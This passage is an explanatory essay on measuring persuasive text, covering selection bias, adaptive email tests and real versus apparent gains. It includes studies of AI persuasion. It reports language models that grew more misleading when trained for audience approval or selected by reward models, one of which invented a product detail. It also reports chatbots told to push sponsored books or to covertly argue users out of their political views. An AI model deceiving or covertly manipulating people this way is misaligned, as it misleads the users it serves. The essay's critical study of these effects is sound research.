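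Each comparison therefore used all 150,000 names, 75,000 on each side. Testing the features separately with groups of that size would have taken 1,425,000 names, and testing every possible combination would have required 262,144 versions.

Bell, Ledolter and Swersey (2006), in *Experimental design on the front lines of marketing*, applied the approach to direct mail by testing 19 features of a credit card mailing. Kowalski (2013), in *Using DOE in Service Quality*, reports five significant effects and a 15% rise in the response rate from this test.

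The 40,000 pieces in the example could have tested seven features in 16 versions, like the Mother Jones mailing that Ledolter and Swersey designed. Each of a feature's two settings would appear in 20,000 pieces, which would reduce the standard error of the feature's effect from 14 orders per 10,000 to 10.

But the mailer still has to choose the settings, so selection bias comes back. Suppose none of the seven features has any effect and the mailer adopts every new setting that did better in the test. Luck would add an average of about four orders per feature to the forecast, so the mailer would expect seven useless changes to bring in 28% more orders. Adopting only statistically significant improvements would reduce the average false gain to about 4%.

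Bell calculated from his email test that the best combination, which used six features that helped and avoided four that hurt, would raise sales by 73%. The team chose those features because of their measured effects in the same test, so the 73% is probably too high. Finding out would require testing the finished email against the control, and Bell doesn't report such a test.

Features can also affect one another. Bell mentions a test in which a free gift and a 15% discount each raised sales, but offering both did no better than the discount alone. Adding the two gains would have overstated the result even if each had been measured perfectly. The opposite can also happen. Kowalski describes a magazine that tested all 16 combinations of four features, sending 2,500 pieces of each. The effect of an "act now" insert depended on whether the package also had a money-back offer, and the best package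 used both. Kowalski reports a rise from 2% to 3.14%, but the 2% was the magazine's historical rate, so some of the difference may come from the season or the list. Mailing the best combination and the old control together would also rule out those explanations.

### Tests that favour the leader

Adaptive tests, such as the Thompson sampling that Meta uses for emails, send more people to whichever version is ahead. This causes problems when response rates change during the test.

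Suppose two emails are equally good, and 20% of recipients open either one on Monday but only 10% do on Saturday. The company emails 10,000 people each day. It splits Monday's recipients equally between the two emails, but the second does better by luck early on, so the company sends it to 90% of Saturday's recipients.

| Email | Opens on Monday | Opens on Saturday | Overall open rate |
|---|---|---|---|
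| First | 1,000 of 5,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 18.3% |
| Second | 1,000 of 5,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 13.6% |

The first email now looks much better only because a smaller share of its recipients got it on Saturday. The company can fix this by comparing the emails within each day, or by dividing each open by the recipient's chance of getting that email. With the second method, an open of the first email counts as two on Monday and as ten on Saturday, and both emails have an estimated open rate of 15%. This weighting adds noise, because 1,000 people now represent all 10,000 of Saturday's recipients.

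Splitting the data afterwards is also less reliable than in an ordinary test. Early responses affected which version later recipients got, so a random half of the recipients isn't independent of the other half. Uniform shrinkage can still work if response rates hold steady and the assumed spread is right. The simplest safeguard is to stop adapting once there is a winner, then divide a fresh sample equally between the winner and the control.

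A company can also plan from the start to measure the winner well. Xu and colleagues point out that choosing and measuring need different numbers of people in each arm. To choose between two challengers, the company needs a good measurement of both, while a precise estimate of the winner's effect requires more people in the winner's arm. Their design balances the two by minimising

(true gap)² × chance of choosing the wrong version + variance of the winner's corrected effect

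where the gap is between the two challengers. The company doesn't know the gap in advance, so it runs a first stage to estimate it and then decides how to divide the remaining people. Xu and colleagues prove that in very large tests, this measures the winner as precisely as if the company had known from the beginning which version was best.

### What a report should state

To judge a winner's lead, a reader needs to know how many versions it beat. A report should give the number of versions tested, the number of people who received each, and the rule for picking the winner. With this information and the response rate, a reader can estimate how much of the lead could be due to luck.

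For AI text, the report should also state how many versions the model generated and how the company chose which ones to test, because the result applies only to the versions tested.

The report should also state whether the final figure comes from new people. If it comes from the test that chose the winner, the report should name the correction and, for shrinkage, give the assumed spread. A company that retests should commit beforehand to publishing the result, whatever it is. The mailer in the example could write: "We wrote three challengers, mailed each to 10,000 people and kept the one with the most orders. We then mailed it and the control to 10,000 new people each. The challenger brought 107 orders and the control 101, a lead of 6 orders, with a 95% interval from −22 to 34."

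## Can a real gain in response still overstate what a text achieves?

Retesting a winning package on a fresh sample removes the luck that helped it win, but it can't correct for measuring the wrong thing. If a mailer judges packages by replies, and one package attracts many people who reply but never pay, the retest will attract the same kind of people, and the package will lead in replies again without bringing in more money.

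### More replies, fewer sales

Hopkins avoided this mistake by comparing advertisements on cost per customer instead of cost per reply. Suppose a magazine mails each of two packages to 50,000 people, at 60 cents per piece. Both let readers order now and pay later, but the challenger also promises a free bag to everyone who replies.

| | Control | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 500 | 650 |
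| Cost per reply | $60 | $46 |
| Share of repliers who pay | 80% | 50% |
| Paid orders | 400 | 325 |
| Cost per paid order | $75 | $92 |

The challenger leads by 150 replies, which is more than four standard errors, so the lead is almost certainly real. The magazine would still lose 75 paid orders by switching, before counting the cost of the bags.

Meta's email trials leave the same question open. Lee and colleagues don't report purchases, which they describe as noisier for each version and slower to arrive. The best AI email got 45% more opens than the best human one, so it would also sell more unless the people who opened it were at least 31% less likely to buy. That could happen if the text made people curious about something other than the product.

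Choosing by purchases would bring back the winner's curse, because purchases are much rarer than opens. Suppose a company sends each of 40 equally good emails to 34,000 people, 20% of recipients open it, and 1% of those who open it buy. Each email then gets about 6,800 opens but only 68 purchases. The email with the most opens would look about 2% better than it is, and the one with the most purchases about 26% better. The company could instead use opens to pick a few finalists, then compare their sales on a large fresh sample.

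For a political campaign, the equivalent of a paid order is a vote, a signature or a donation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 people. AI conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but they found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. Supplying information drove the changes in attitude, but they found no evidence that it drove actions. A campaign that wants signatures should therefore count signatures when it chooses a text, because the text with the highest agreement ratings may not gain the most signatures.

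### The book or the dollar

Shoppers may also accept a recommendation without much wanting the product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. A computer randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

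Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised the share only to 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

Everyone then chose between keeping the book and taking $1. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet only 30.3% to 38.7% of people in each group kept theirs, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction, since people who had merely gone along with it should have given up their books more readily. This is reasonable, but with about 400 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

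The result also depends on whose gain we count. If 35% of people in each group kept their book, whether or not it was sponsored, about 21% of the persuaded group kept a sponsored book, compared with 8% of the search group. That would be a large gain for the sponsors but not for the shop, because the chatbot changed which books people chose without clearly increasing the number who preferred a book to a dollar.

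The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, a drop of roughly one in seven among those who had kept one. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group. Nobody spent their own money, and the experiment covered one session and one kind of product, so the results don't show how many of a shop's persuaded customers would return a purchase or shop elsewhere next time.

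### Persuasive but less accurate

An opinion rating doesn't measure whether the text was true. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to score the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as accurate. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Among the open models, using a reward model to choose replies raised persuasion by 2.32 points but cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was larger in the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training. These made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. A person talking to the most persuasive AI therefore received between six and seven inaccurate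 claims instead of about one, and about 15 accurate claims instead of five.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the total number of claims, and the models and instructions that produced the most claims also tended to produce a higher share of inaccurate ones.

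A retest on new people wouldn't reveal inaccurate claims, because people mostly can't detect them. In the later experiments against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A company that selects text by its effect on opinion needs a separate check for accuracy.

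### Training to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether models become less honest when they learn from an audience's choices. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and another language model played an audience of 20 characters, who explained their reactions and voted. One method trained the model to imitate the version with more votes, and a second also trained it to predict the audience's reactions.

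They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories per task, and another language model flagged false or misleading texts. These are the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged texts before training | Flagged texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 9 | 13 |
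| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 23 | 27 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 58 | 74 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 52 | 66 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 17 | 49 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 80 | 57 |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although nobody bought anything. The 6.3% is how far Llama's win rate rose above 50% under the simpler method, which increased misleading pitches by 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from the second method and amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024.

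By the square-root shortcut, an increase that small could easily be due to chance. Only the rise in Qwen's social media posts, where flagged texts nearly tripled, is clearly larger than chance in the table. Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading. Both election results point towards more disinformation, but neither is convincing alone. So the experiment gives good evidence that training for popularity can make a model less truthful, but much weaker evidence that it usually does.

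El and Zou checked one of the gains by asking real people to compare product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama. In 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy, almost the same share as in the simulation. That supports the gain in appeal for this task, but the test measured stated preferences rather than sales. One trained model also described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't give the material. A customer who bought the watch because of that claim might return it.

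Simulated audiences are a less reliable guide to how much deception would help a text with real audiences. When El and Zou described the characters by details such as age, education and income instead of by biography, on average misleading pitches and populist language still increased and election disinformation didn't change. Encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou also warn that a simulated audience may prefer writing that resembles its own, while real users can draw on outside knowledge and reject invented facts.

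### Fading and wear-out

Unlike an order, which is complete when the customer pays, a change of opinion has to last until the person votes or acts on it. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

The experiments against human persuaders had a longer follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk from more than five points to 1.5. In the fundraising experiment, Save the Children kept the money from the first conversation, but neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

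Wear-out from repeated mailings is a different kind of loss, and testing a message on people who have never seen it can't measure that loss. The direct-mail evidence for wear-out is thin. Hatch gives no data for the rule that a second mailing brings half the response of the first. Hopkins's best mail-order advertisement brought replies at an average of 41 cents each for two years. This doesn't disprove the rule, because the cost could have risen from 35 cents in the first year to 47 in the second, and new readers may have kept seeing the advertisement for the first time.

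Wear-out can make a challenger look better than it is. Suppose a company has already mailed the control to its customers and drew a 1.0% response. If Hatch's rule holds, the control would draw 0.5% now, while an equally good new package would draw 1.0%. The challenger would double the response, and a retest on other customers who had received the control would show the same gain. But the lead would disappear once customers had seen both packages equally often. To avoid this error, the company can test on people who have received neither package, then mail each group the same package again to see how quickly the response falls.

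### From paid participants to ordinary recipients

A mailer's response rate counts everyone who was sent the package, including people who threw it away unopened. Most experiments on AI persuasion count only people whom researchers paid to read a message or talk to a chatbot. To estimate the effect on a whole population, we also need to know how many people the message would reach:

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

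If 5% of voters had a conversation that moved their opinions by 9.4 points, the average voter would move by less than half a point. The people who choose to have such conversations may also be harder or easier to persuade than survey participants.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure persuasion in everyday use by building a chatbot and recruiting registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation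 about the policy.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one open conversation. Part of the difference came from reach, since the quiet chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject. After adjusting for this, Velez and colleagues still estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on the people it did reach.

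The messages were also weaker. The quiet chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation that mentioned it, compared with 212 in the open one. So the tenfold gap doesn't measure how much of its effect an identical message loses outside a survey. Repetition didn't seem to make up for the weaker messages. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments, but their views shifted no further.

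People in the quiet persuasion group were also less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend, by 0.113 standard deviations on each question. A company could therefore change opinions slightly but lose customers, and an opinion rating would not show the loss. Even this experiment didn't quite match ordinary use, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more chances to persuade them.

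Including the cost of reaching people makes the comparison closer to Hopkins's cost per customer. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses simulations to estimate that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded by AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. On those figures, AI would persuade at most about twice as many voters for the same money, and only if the campaign could find enough voters willing to talk to a chatbot.
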